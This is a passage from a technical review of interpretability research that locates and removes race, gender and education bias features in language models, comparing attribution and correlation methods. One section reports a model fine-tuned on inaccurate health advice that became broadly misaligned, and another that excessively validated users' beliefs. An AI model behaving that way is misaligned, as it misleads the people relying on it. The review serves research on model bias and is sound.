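Shan and Mueller used descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalog of autoencoder features, to see what the top attributed features respond to. Of the five they present, from layers 29 to 39, two respond to numbers and dates, two to programming syntax, and one to technical scientific terms. None responds to names, occupations or demographic groups.

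The researchers interpret these features as proxies for competence. In their view, the model learned in training to associate formal and technical language with certain groups, and it uses these signs of sophistication when it assigns a race or gender to an occupation. If so, removing the features would weaken the stereotypes without erasing what the model knows about names.

For this to work, the features would have to respond differently to different occupations, for example by firing on "engineer" but not on "janitor". Shan and Mueller don't report the features' activations by occupation. They also found these features on prompts about names, and a list of first names doesn't seem technical or academic.

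The features could instead help the model keep to the required format. A strict list with a dash on every line resembles code and tables more than ordinary prose. Three of the five example texts that Shan and Mueller show contain hyphens or dashes, though that may be a coincidence. Shan and Mueller also found the same kinds of feature near the top for both race and gender, as expected if both tasks use the same layout. As explained earlier, format features can also rank high with a single-label target.

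The accuracy on names fits this explanation too. Removing the top 100 features lowered the model's accuracy at labeling names by only two percentage points, even though those features account for most of the attribution. If many of them raise the scores of all the labels together, removing them would not change which label scores highest. Redundancy among features could also explain the small drop.

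But format features alone cannot explain the fall in race bias, for the same reason. Something else among the 100 features per layer must have changed which race the model chose. The five that Shan and Mueller describe may not be the ones responsible.

The descriptions are not fully reliable for this model. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B at only three layers (9, 20 and 31), so at least four of the five features come from dictionaries trained on the original model. Those dictionaries work nearly as well on the tuned model as measured by its prediction loss, but they reconstruct its activations less accurately. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that they may miss some features the model acquired during instruction tuning. The missing features could include stereotypes acquired at that stage.

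One of the same researchers later studied competence directly. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed the average activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences by self-described beginners to get a direction for expertise. Moving the models' activations along this direction changed how complex their answers were. In a test with 111 resumes for an IT job, pushing Gemma 2 9B away from expertise reduced the share of candidates it would hire from 78.4 to 52.7 percent, but pushing it toward expertise had no effect.

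So the model represents competence and can use it in decisions, as the proxy theory requires. The link to demographics is less clear. Fuentes and Mueller report that Gemma 2 9B gave relatively high expertise scores to users who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or low-income, which is not what a conventional stereotype would produce. Elsewhere they describe the differences by race and gender as not significant. They did not examine the five features. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups.

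### The missing control

Shan and Mueller do not report what happens when they remove the same number of random features. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell how much of an improvement comes from the choice of features and how much comes from removing any features at all.

This matters for race because a general disturbance might overturn weak preferences first. Gemma's preference for labeling "Ming" as Asian is probably much stronger than its preference for labeling an engineer as Asian. A disturbance at the last token of each word could therefore make the occupation labels more random while leaving most name labels intact, which would look the same as successful debiasing.

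The correlation results count against the simplest version of this idea, since removing an equally long list of features chosen by correlation made race bias worse. But removing those features may have disrupted the model less, because attribution favors features with high activations, while correlation can select features that activate weakly or rarely. Removing the correlation features also changed perplexity much less, which is consistent with this explanation.

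Other researchers have included such a control. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed 50 random neurons in Llama, the average probability of the stereotyped answer went from 67.66 to 67.68 percent. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026), a study of an image model, compares the chosen attention heads with the same number of random heads from the same layers and repeats the random draw ten times to see how much the results vary.

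Autoencoder features need a stricter control than neurons or attention heads. If about 100 of the 16,384 features in a layer are active at a given token, a random set of 100 will contain less than one active feature on average, so removing that set will usually do nothing. Almost any deliberately chosen set would look effective by comparison. A fair control would draw random features that are about as active as the chosen ones at the same tokens.

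## Why did the ranking reverse for education?

When Gemma 2 9B labeled occupations with education levels, attribution did worst, although it had done best on race. Removing attribution features raised the KL divergence from 1.692 to 2.969, while removing correlation features lowered it to 1.172. Shan and Mueller conclude that each kind of bias needs its own selection method. However, they scored education against a different standard from race and gender, and a few occupations may account for much of the change.

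The model chose from five labels: high school, associate, bachelor, master and doctoral. The table shows the education score after each edit. The unedited model scored 1.692.

| Features found on | Attribution | Correlation | Intersection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education and occupations | 2.969 | 1.172 | 1.600 | 2.872 |
| Race and occupations | 2.018 | 1.565 | 1.614 | 2.927 |
| Gender and occupations | 2.266 | 1.650 | 1.677 | 2.266 |

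Removing attribution features made the score worse whichever task they came from. Removing correlation features improved the score, lowering it by 31 percent when they came from the education task but by only 8 percent for race and 2 percent for gender. Shan and Mueller apparently chose and tested the education features on the same 41 prompts, so part of the 31 percent reduction may not hold on new prompts.

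Removing the attribution set for education also lowered race and gender bias by about 10 percent each. The drop in gender bias was larger than from removing any set found on the gender tasks, although it amounts to only about five changed answers.

### Prior collapse

Shan and Mueller call attribution's failure "prior collapse", because the edited model tends to answer "Bachelor" whatever the occupation. Its answers for "teacher" went from 75 percent Bachelor and 25 percent Master before the edit to all Bachelor after it. Its answers for "counselor" went from 75 percent Master to 86 percent Bachelor and 14 percent High school. For "developer", the share of Master answers fell from 12 percent to zero. In their view, the attributed features encode statistical shortcuts, and without them the model defaults to the most frequent education level in its training data.

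A simpler explanation is that these features carry information about the occupation. If a feature that responds to "counselor" raises the probability of "Master", it gets a high attribution score, and removing it may make the model give a default answer instead.

This would also help explain why the same kind of edit reduced race bias. Losing information about the occupation can improve race labels because they should not depend on it, whereas education labels should. Across all 41 occupations, the unedited model's labels are 57 percent male, and each race gets between 19 and 28 percent. If every occupation received this overall mix, the KL would be 0.01 for gender and 0.02 for race. But if teachers received the model's overall mix of education labels, their KL would rise from about 0.30 to 1.73, based on the official figures discussed below.

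It is less clear why the default should be Bachelor. Shan and Mueller did not measure how often each level appears in the training data. The unedited model's most common label is Associate (40.5 percent), ahead of Bachelor (31.1 percent), so a model that defaulted to its own most common label would have output Associate.

Removing correlation features instead spread the answers for "teacher" out to 12 percent High school, 38 percent Bachelor and 50 percent Master. For "lawyer", Shan and Mueller write in their main text that the answers became more concentrated on the doctoral level, but they report in their appendix that the answers spread from 100 percent Doctoral to 29 percent Bachelor, 29 percent Master and 43 percent Doctoral. The appendix is more likely to be right, since it gives the numbers and a share of 100 percent cannot rise.

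They also cite "CEO" as an example of answers becoming less concentrated, but its answers became more concentrated. The most common label went from Doctoral (62 percent) to Master (75 percent).

### Scoring against the workforce

A perfect education score requires the mix of degrees found among real workers in each occupation, not an even split. Shan and Mueller do not list the shares they used, but an older Bureau of Labor Statistics table, *Educational attainment for workers 25 years and older by detailed occupation*, shows how the scoring works. In 2009, 46.9 percent of elementary school teachers had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification and 44.9 percent had a master's. The unedited model's score for "teacher" would then be

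0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.469) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.449) = 0.508 − 0.211 = 0.30

After prior collapse, it would be

1 × log₂(1/0.469) = 1.09

In newer figures from the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the bachelor's share for elementary and middle school teachers was 43.9 percent in 2022, which would raise the second score to 1.19.

The next table applies the 2009 figures to the other occupations and compares the results with an even split among the five labels. Workers with no degree are counted as High school, and the rest of the unedited answers for "developer" are assumed to be Bachelor.

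| Occupation | Features removed | KL from real workers | KL from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | None | 0.30 | 1.51 |
| Teacher | Attribution | 1.09 | 2.32 |
| Teacher | Correlation | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Counselor | None | 0.53 | 1.51 |
| Counselor | Attribution | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Developer | None | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Developer | Attribution | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| Lawyer | None | 0.05 | 2.32 |
| Lawyer | Correlation | 1.98 | 0.77 |

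Spreading the answers about lawyers looks like a large improvement when the reference is an even split, but it is a large step backward when the reference is real lawyers, 96.5 percent of whom had a doctoral or professional degree. Correlation's better average therefore cannot come from spreading answers indiscriminately. Other occupations must have improved enough to outweigh cases like this one.

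For occupations with a mix of degrees, spreading can still improve the score without improving the answers. One in eight of the edited model's answers for "teacher" is High school, which is wrong for nearly all teachers, yet the score improves from 0.30 to 0.20. This improvement depends on how the seven official categories are merged into five. If "some college, no degree" counts as Associate instead of High school, correlation's score for "teacher" becomes 0.58, worse than before the edit. Shan and Mueller do not say which rule they used.

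### Degrees held and degrees required

Shan and Mueller describe the task as predicting educational requirements, but they only prompt the model to pick an education level for each word. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Measures of education and training*, the reference data show the highest level workers have attained, which is not necessarily the level the job requires.

Prior collapse looks less harmful for teachers if the question is about the education the job requires. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Field of degree* (2025) lists a bachelor's degree as the typical entry-level education for elementary school teachers, although 49 percent of them hold an advanced degree. With a bachelor's degree as the right answer, attribution ablation raised the share of right answers for "teacher" from 75 to 100 percent, and correlation ablation lowered it to 38 percent.

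Correlation ablation also made the answers for "lawyer" worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lawyers* reports that more than 99.5 percent of lawyers in 2024 had jobs requiring a professional degree, so the unedited model's answer was right every time. But attribution ablation made the answers for "counselor" much worse. Another table in the Bureau's *Field of degree* series gives a master's degree as the typical entry level for educational and career counselors, and the share of Master answers fell from 75 percent to zero.

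The choice of reference could also change whether an edit appears to reduce gender bias. In the United States, 21 percent of software developers are women, according to *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026). Suppose an edit changes a model's eight answers for "developer" from seven male and one female to four of each. The KL falls from 0.46 to 0 if the reference is an even split, but rises from 0.04 to 0.30 if the reference is the real workforce.

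Researchers use both standards. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares race and gender in 41 occupations with labor statistics and tests whether models exaggerate existing differences. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) uses an even split, as Shan and Mueller do for race and gender. An even split is reasonable if a job title should reveal nothing about a person's race or gender. But an edit that makes labels less dependent on occupation will tend to score well by that standard and poorly on education, even if its effect on the model is the same in both tasks.

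### The weight of single occupations

The three reported cases of prior collapse explain little of the rise in the average. Their scores rise by 0.4 to 0.9 each in the table above, or about 2.2 in total. The average across 41 occupations rises from 1.692 to 2.969, which is a total increase of about 52.

One occupation may account for most of the rise in the average education score. Shan and Mueller mention increases of up to 39.9 for individual occupations on the education task. Gender scores cannot exceed 1 and race scores cannot exceed 2, so the 39.9 must be for an education score. If it belongs to the main attribution result, a single occupation produced about three-quarters of the rise. Without that occupation, the average would be about 2.0, still worse than the unedited model's but by much less.

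The size of the number suggests that it came from a label with a share of zero in the reference. KL is infinite if the model uses such a label, so programs often replace the zero with a tiny value. If that value is 10⁻¹², an occupation whose answers all have such a label scores log₂(10¹²), or 39.9. The label is unlikely to have been Bachelor, because even among lawyers 0.8 percent had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and labeling every lawyer Bachelor would give a score of only 7. The largest increase may therefore have nothing to do with prior collapse.

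An outlier like this could also explain an odd result in the first table. Removing the attribution features found on race gave a score of 2.018, but removing only those not shared with correlation gave 2.927. One occupation with a score near 39.9 adds 0.97 to the average, slightly more than the 0.909 difference between these scores.

Correlation's improvement may likewise come mostly from replacing Associate answers with High school. The unedited model answered Associate 40.5 percent of the time, but only 8.8 percent of US workers had an associate degree as their highest qualification in 2009. Against that overall share, an occupation labeled Associate all eight times scores 3.5. Changing all eight answers to High school would lower the score to 0.8, even though the answers would still be identical. Making this change for about eight occupations would be enough to produce correlation's whole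 improvement. Features that correlate with the model's Associate answers might help produce them, so removing those features could cause such changes. Shan and Mueller do not report the overall share of each label after the edits, which would show whether it did.

The individual examples are also based on very few answers. The change for "teacher" after attribution ablation is two answers out of eight, and the change for "developer" is one. The percentages for "counselor" and "lawyer" after the edits are consistent with seven valid answers rather than eight.

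In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, removing attribution features again made the model overuse Bachelor, which supports the idea that these features carry information about occupations. But every method increased the model's education bias, by 1.7 to 2.7 percent, so correlation's advantage did not reappear. The small model was much worse at the task to begin with, and Shan and Mueller think it had not learned reliable links between occupations and education. The evidence that removing attribution features can erase useful distinctions is therefore stronger than the evidence that correlation is the right method for education.

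### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could resolve some of the uncertainty without running the model again. They could rescore the existing answers for race and gender against labor statistics, score education by the typical entry requirement, and report the median across occupations as well as the average. If correlation leads on KL but not on the share of correct requirements, its advantage comes from how education is scored. If its lead disappears in the median, a few occupations are responsible for it.

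Testing what the attributed features do would require a new experiment. Researchers could take several hundred occupations, choose features using half of them and test those features on the other half, and ask the model explicitly for the minimum education each job requires. Recording the probabilities of all five labels would give much more detail than eight single answers. Researchers could also include invented words to find the model's default answer when it has no information about the occupation.

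The experiment would also need to remove an equal number of similarly active random features for comparison, as Hoang and colleagues did. They also added back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors did not affect the result. If attributed features carry information about occupations, removing them should move the probabilities for "counselor" and "lawyer" toward those for an invented word, and removing the matched random features should not. If both removals have the same effect, prior collapse results from disturbing the model and is weak evidence about attribution.

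## Do other direct comparisons favour attribution?

Four other groups have compared attribution with scores based on activations or correlations. In all four studies, attribution found neurons or features with larger effects on the output. It is less clear whether it also found better places to intervene. Only one of the studies is about social bias, and it measured the damage to the model's other abilities for only one of its two methods.

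### Bias neurons in four languages

Gamboa and colleagues compared integrated gap gradients, which score a neuron by its contribution to the gap between two group words, with activation probability entropy, which selects neurons that fire mostly on one kind of stereotyped sentence. They searched three models for neurons linked to seven kinds of bias (gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, nationality, disability and socioeconomic status) in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They set the selected neurons to zero and measured bias on BBQ's ambiguous questions.

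| Model | Unedited | Entropy neurons removed | Gap-gradient neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.38 (−20%) | 0.07 (−85%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 (−1%) | 0.47 (−22%) |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.37 (−5%) | 0.29 (−26%) |

Attribution gave a lower bias score than the entropy method in all 12 combinations of model and language. The entropy method increased German bias in Llama (from 0.21 to 0.30) and in Olmo (from 0.55 to 0.60). Its best result was for Filipino in Llama, where bias fell from 0.34 to 0.09, but attribution reduced it to 0.00.

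Attribution did better even though it removed fewer neurons. It selected 500, about 0.1 percent of the neurons in Llama, while the entropy method selected an average of 747 for each kind of bias in Llama, 975 in Olmo and 1,691 in Gemma. But one attribution search took 9 to 13 hours on a graphics card, compared with less than 10 minutes for the entropy method.

The percentages probably overstate the fall in bias across the whole benchmark. Gamboa and colleagues average scores over only the 150 stereotypes on which the unedited model scored highest, and they give the highest-ranked ones the most weight. Scores chosen for being extreme tend to become less extreme after any disturbance to the model, so a more disruptive edit will tend to look better on this measure.

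### What each method could find

The two methods used different data. Attribution compared two answers to the same fill-in prompt, so topic and style matched. The entropy method compared stereotyped sentences with Wikipedia text, which can make neurons that only respond to a topic look like bias neurons.

Gamboa and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia also differs in style, so a neuron that responds to informal writing could pass. The entropy rule should exclude some of these neurons, because a neuron that fires on informal sentences about all seven topics is not specific to any of them.

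The same rule also excludes neurons that might be useful. A neuron that fired equally often on all seven kinds of stereotyped sentence and never on Wikipedia text would be an ideal neuron for bias in general. But the method would reject it, because its base-2 entropy would be log₂ 7 = 2.81, close to the maximum of 3 for eight conditions.

Such general neurons may be common. When Gamboa and colleagues ran attribution separately for each kind of bias, the sets of 500 neurons for any two kinds overlapped by 11 to 81 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent expected by chance. In Gemma, the set for nationality bias overlapped with the other sets by an average of 60 percent. If many of the neurons that drive biased answers are shared across kinds of bias, a method that looks for specialized neurons is at a disadvantage.

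The researchers interpret the overlap as a sign that gender, nationality and class are central to how models represent bias. But in every attribution prompt the model has to fill a blank with one word, so some of the shared neurons may help with that task rather than represent bias. Overlap between languages was lower, at 7 to 31 percent, and pairs that included Filipino had some of the lowest values. The researchers explain this by the small amount of Filipino text in the training data, but their Filipino sentences cover only gender and sexual orientation, which could also reduce the overlap.

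In Llama, most of the attributed neurons are in the last two of its 32 layers, though those for disability are more often in early layers. This is a little puzzling, because the answer to an attribution prompt is a group word, while the answer to a BBQ prompt is the letter A, B or C. A last-layer neuron that only promotes the word "Women" can't affect the choice of letter, because no later layer can use its output. Either the neurons in earlier layers caused most of the effect on BBQ answers, or some of the late ones affect many kinds of short answers, in which case removing them could also disrupt answers unrelated to bias.

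A fairer comparison would use the matched sentences for both methods. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) uses matched sentences for an activation score, ranking neurons by how much their activation changes when the prompt mentions a different demographic group. Zeroing the top neuron alone changed bias on ambiguous BBQ questions by only 0.12 percentage points. The study never removed more than 40 neurons, so its results don't show whether removing 500 would work.

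### Why a model that guesses looks unbiased

The BBQ score can also fall because an edit has damaged the model. Suppose a model answers N ambiguous questions, giving B stereotyped answers, C answers that go against the stereotype, and "unknown" for the rest. Its accuracy is the share of "unknown" answers, so 1 − accuracy is (B + C)/N. The score from the first section becomes

s = (B + C)/N × [2B/(B + C) − 1] = (B − C)/N

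*MBBQ* (2024), a multilingual version of the benchmark, defines its score directly in this form. Random guesses add equally to B and C on average, so they cancel out. The next table shows how four imaginary models might each answer 300 ambiguous questions, and how often each would be right when the text does give the answer.

| Model | Stereotyped | Opposite | Unknown | Bias score | Accuracy when the text gives the answer |
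|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Guesses at random | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 33% |
| Always "unknown" | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Always stereotyped | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The first three models have the same bias score, but only one of them is useful. *KoBBQ* (2023), the Korean version, therefore recommends reading the bias score together with accuracy. A model that always picks the same letter would also score zero if the stereotyped answer and its opposite appear under that letter equally often.

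Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that some of the company's models got a BBQ bias score of 0 without answering the questions. Staff took the score as progress until one of the benchmark's developers asked whether the models were answering at all.

Partial damage can have a similar effect. Parrish and colleagues found that weaker models' mistakes on ambiguous questions followed stereotypes less often. The rate was 56 percent for the weakest model they tested and about 77 percent for the strongest. If both models made the same number of mistakes, the weaker one's bias score would be less than a quarter of the stronger one's (0.12 against 0.54 before scaling for accuracy). *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) found that prompts meant to reduce bias lowered the BBQ score but also made models less accurate on questions whose answer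 was in the text.

Other benchmarks can miss damage too. Veloso and Schütze zeroed ten attributed neurons in Llama and measured the gap between the probabilities of masculine and feminine words. The gap shrank by about a tenth both in sentences with no gender cues (from 6.5 to 5.8 points, which was not statistically significant) and in sentences that do indicate a gender (from 45.6 to 40.3 points). The edit seems to have weakened gendered predictions in general, but a test with only neutral sentences would have shown just what looks like a small reduction in bias.

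### How much of the improvement could be guessing?

Gamboa and colleagues report the bias score for BBQ, but not accuracy on the questions that have an answer in the text. They also gave the models multiple-choice knowledge tests in the same four languages. Removing the attributed neurons reduced accuracy on these tests by 10.3 percentage points in Llama, 4.4 in Gemma and 1.5 in Olmo.

These results allow a rough estimate of how much guessing could have contributed. Suppose the edited model guesses on a share q of all questions and otherwise answers as before. Its bias score is then (1 − q) times the original. If the knowledge questions have four options each, its accuracy falls from a to (1 − q)a + 0.25q, which gives

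q = (a − a′) / (a − 0.25)

where a′ is the accuracy after the edit.

| Model | Knowledge accuracy | Implied share of guesses | Measured fall in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5% → 43.2% | 36% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.1% → 52.7% | 14% | 22% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 41.0% → 39.5% | 9% | 26% |

The implied share of guesses is also the percentage by which guessing alone would lower the bias score. Guessing could account for most of the improvement in Gemma, but less than half in Llama and about a third in Olmo, so the attributed neurons probably have some connection with bias. The estimate is rough because an edit may disrupt BBQ answers more or less than answers to knowledge questions.

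Llama's improvement is the largest but the most suspect, because the model lost over a third of its advantage over guessing. Its Filipino bias score of 0.00 could mean that it learned to answer "unknown" where it should, or that it picked one letter almost every time. Reporting how often it chose each option would show which happened.

The researchers did not run the knowledge tests after removing the entropy neurons. Removing them may have done little damage as well as little good. If so, attribution's advantage would partly come from making a more disruptive edit. The researchers also did not report a control in which they removed random neurons.

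### Misaligned answers and excessive validation

Dupre la Tour and Mossing did include a random control, but they studied different behaviors. Their first model had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had become more broadly misaligned. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they selected two sets of 100 features. One set had the largest differences in attribution between bad and good completions of the same prompts. The other had the largest differences in activation between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one.

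They then steered with each feature individually, and GPT-5 graded the answers. They suppressed the feature in the misaligned model to try to make it behave better, and amplified it in the well-behaved model to try to make it behave worse. In both directions and for both behaviors, more of the attribution features had an effect, and their average effect was larger. Many of these effects were outside the range typical of random features, so those were not just the result of disturbing the model.

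This is good evidence that attribution finds features that can steer a model, but weaker evidence that attribution beats correlation, because the two scores measure different things. The activation difference measures how two models differ, including changes from training that have nothing to do with the bad behavior, while attribution compares good and bad answers from a single model. The researchers expect activation differences to do even worse when the models differ in more ways.

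Computing both scores from the same activations would not have worked. Their attribution score uses activations on the prompt, which are the same whichever completion follows. Only the gradients differ, so the difference in activation would be zero for every feature. An activation score could compare activations on the tokens of the good and bad completions without needing a second model, but it would then also pick up features that respond to the bad text after the model has started writing it.

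The same feature ranked first by attribution for both behaviors. It responds to heated political writing and promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". Amplifying it increased misaligned answers by 53 percent and excessive validation by 40 percent, more than any other feature on either list. It appears to represent a provocative tone rather than either behavior specifically. If a similar feature ranked first in a search for social bias, suppressing it might reduce offensive answers but also make the model worse at summarizing a political speech.

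### Comparisons on the same prompts

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) came closer to a fair test. They tested four models on tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and doing arithmetic. For each task, they selected up to 10 autoencoder features by attribution and the same number by correlation with the log-probability of the right answer. They selected the features on four-fifths of the prompts, then removed them while running the models on the rest.

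The attribution features had the larger average effect in all 28 combinations of model and task. The difference averaged 0.95 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, ranging from 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B to 2.03 in Gemma 2 9B. Attribution still led in every model after the researchers divided each effect by the size of the change to the model's activations. This adjusts for an advantage attribution might have because it favors highly active features, whose removal changes the activations more.

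One detail of the selection favored attribution. For attribution, Guo and colleagues chose the features whose estimated effects had the largest sum, so the effects mostly push in the same direction. They ranked correlation features by absolute value, which can combine features with opposite effects. If removing one feature raises the log-probability by 1 and removing another lowers it by 1, the two may cancel out when removed together. They measured the average effect of the whole set, so cancellation would make correlation look worse even if each feature had a strong effect by itself.

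Attribution's lead was also smaller against better statistical scores. Attribution beat a simple difference in mean activation in 24 of the 28 cases, and the two were practically tied in Gemma 2 2B. Attribution beat FDFI, a statistical method that accounts for dependence between features, in 23 cases, but that lead might not hold for a different selection of tasks.

Attribution's advantage also depends on the size of the edit. In another test, Guo and colleagues checked whether attribution could identify which of the features already selected by FDFI had the strongest steering effect per unit of change. It was right in all 28 cases when the changes were small, in 16 when they steered by an amount equal to each feature's maximum activation, and in 5 when they steered by five times that amount. Chance would give about 3. This is expected, because attribution scores are based on the gradient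 at the model's current activations. The results suggest that attribution is more reliable for removing features than for amplifying them strongly.

But Guo and colleagues note that whether a larger effect on the answer makes an intervention better depends on the goal. They did not measure side effects.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured one kind of side effect. (Aaron Mueller also co-wrote the study of race and gender bias discussed earlier.) They generated sentences labeled for tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and chose one feature for each value of these concepts, such as positive sentiment or past tense. They did this first by correlation with the label and then by attribution to the output of a classifier for the concept. They steered with each feature and recorded the change in all the concepts. Their selectivity score is

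selectivity = change in the intended concept / total change in the other concepts

Features chosen by attribution generally changed the concepts much more than those chosen by correlation, but their selectivity was slightly lower. Suppose a correlation feature changes the intended concept by 1 and the others by a total of 2, while an attribution feature changes them by 3 and 7. The attribution feature's selectivity is then 0.43 instead of 0.5. If we steered with it more weakly, so that it also changed the intended concept by 1, it would change the others by about 2.3, slightly more than the correlation feature does, assuming its effects shrink in proportion.

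Correlation features were not very selective either. In Gemma 2 2B, their average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.67, depending on the autoencoder, so the unintended changes usually added up to more than the intended one. Attribution's greater strength comes partly from the design of the test, because attribution selected features for their effect on a classifier's output and the researchers then measured the results with similar classifiers. Its lower selectivity is harder to attribute to the test, because an ordinary attribution score does not penalize a feature for also changing other things.

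### Equal data, equal numbers and equal damage

The table compares these studies with Shan and Mueller's experiment on race, gender and education.

| Study | Same data for both scores | Same number of units | Damage measured for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and Mueller | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gamboa and colleagues | No | No | No, only for attribution |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | No | Yes | No |
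| Guo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mueller and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only changes in other concepts |

None of these comparisons was made at equal damage to the model. Even when Shan and Mueller removed the same number of features with each method, the attribution edits raised perplexity far more.

Researchers could instead vary how many units they remove and plot the fall in bias against the loss of other abilities for each method. In Llama, for example, they could keep removing entropy neurons until knowledge accuracy also fell by 10.3 points, then compare the bias scores. If attribution still reduced bias much more, that would be much better evidence that it finds neurons more closely tied to bias. If the gap closed, the original result would mostly reflect how strongly each edit disrupted the model.

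## What can features found by correlation do, and where do they fail?

A feature can be useful even if its effect on the output is small. Someone checking a hospital's model for bias may first want to know what the model links with a patient's race, and correlation can find such links quickly. Correlation is less dependable for removing them. Ahsan and Wallace's study of hospital notes illustrates both points.

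### A feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace built the sparse probe described earlier, which predicts a patient's race from discharge notes, using autoencoder features from the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. In both models, the feature with the largest weight responds to the term "African-American". They scored this feature by AUROC, the probability that it is more active on a random Black patient's note than on a random white patient's (0.5 is chance). The score was 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

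The feature also fires on conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). More troublingly, it fires on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with a similar pattern in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

The other features that the probe ranked highly have little to do with race. In the 2B model, the next four respond to medication, diagnoses, conditions of old age and people in authority. They may reflect other differences between the two groups of patients in the data, such as age, so a high rank alone does not show that a feature represents race.

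Existing descriptions of features can mislead too. Neuronpedia labels one feature as vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in hospital notes it fires on heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another model write new descriptions based on hospital text.

### Making a patient "more Black"

Ahsan and Wallace amplified the feature while the models processed 500 summaries of hospital stays, to test whether it affects their output. The models had to give the patient's race and a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 0.51 in the 2B model and 0.80 in the 9B model. Amplifying a feature for white patients changed the share by −0.01 and 0.09. None of the models' explanations mentioned race.

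The two sets of features came from different layers, because the middle-layer candidates for white patients also fired on phrases like "white blood cell". But weak steering cannot explain the difference in the 9B model, because the model named the intended race every time when steered toward white patients and only 78 percent of the time when steered toward Black patients.

The edit may have changed more than the patient's race, although Ahsan and Wallace describe it as changing only that. The feature also fires on gunshot wounds and incarceration, so amplifying it may add information about violence. When they changed race by writing it into the notes instead, the effects were much smaller. The largest was 0.51 logits, which can move the probability of "yes" by at most 13 percentage points. They asked different questions about those notes, so the comparison is loose. Writing the race into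 the note and asking about belligerence would show how much of the increase comes from race alone.

### Invented patients and real notes

Ahsan and Wallace then tried removing the feature. They asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition and to include the patient's race, generating 500 cases for each condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black. For the prompting column, they added an instruction to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes.

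| Condition and model | Unedited | Feature removed | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 73% | 84% |
| Gestational hypertension (2B) | 85% | 52% | 71% |
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 46% | 64% |

Removing the feature lowered the share by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for prompting. Some of the 34-point drop may come from the autoencoder, because the edit replaced the model's activations with an imperfect reconstruction. Ahsan and Wallace do not report a run that used the reconstruction without removing the feature.

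The task also suits the feature unusually well, because the model has to write the patient's race and steering had already shown that the feature can make it write "African American". The researchers also chose conditions on which the feature fires strongly.

The more realistic tasks used existing notes and cases with the patient's race added. In three tasks, the model predicted from a hospital note whether the patient was at risk of a condition. In the fourth, Q-Pain, it chose whether to prescribe pain medication, which every patient in the set should have received. The racial gap in the next table is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit for the Black version, minus the same difference for the white version.

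| Task | Model | Racial gap before editing | Fall in the Yes–No difference after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Q-Pain | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Q-Pain | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

The 9B model was less likely to give Black patients pain medication, while the 2B model was more likely to. For these tasks, Ahsan and Wallace removed all of the layer's features whose descriptions concerned race or ethnicity, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model.

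The last column measures the change in the answer, not the change in bias. The racial gap fell by 0.05 (about 10 percent) for fibroids and 0.03 (about 17 percent) for gestational hypertension, and did not change in the other three cases. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five cases. In the cocaine task, however, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to say "Yes" for white patients.

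Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race is relatively localized in simple tasks but more dispersed in complex ones, where it may be entangled with medical concepts. Removing race features from five consecutive layers worked no better than removing them from one. This information may have spread to other features or tokens before the first of those layers.

This result was partly predictable from an attribution score. Ahsan and Wallace estimated each race feature's effect on the answer, and the largest estimate was about 0.07 logits. The features detected race well, but these answers hardly depended on them.

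In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) report similarly mixed results for neurons in three other models. They trained probes to detect race and ethnicity, then looked for neurons in the last four layers whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe. Some of these neurons promoted the names of groups, while others promoted Chinese surnames, Caribbean countries or words about colonization. When notes only implied a patient's race, for example by mentioning a language, the direction for white patients promoted "Russian" and "Moscow", probably because the notes mention language for some patients and not others.

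Hu and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' normal positive activations by −5. This changed some biased predictions, but substantial bias remained.

### Race information without race features

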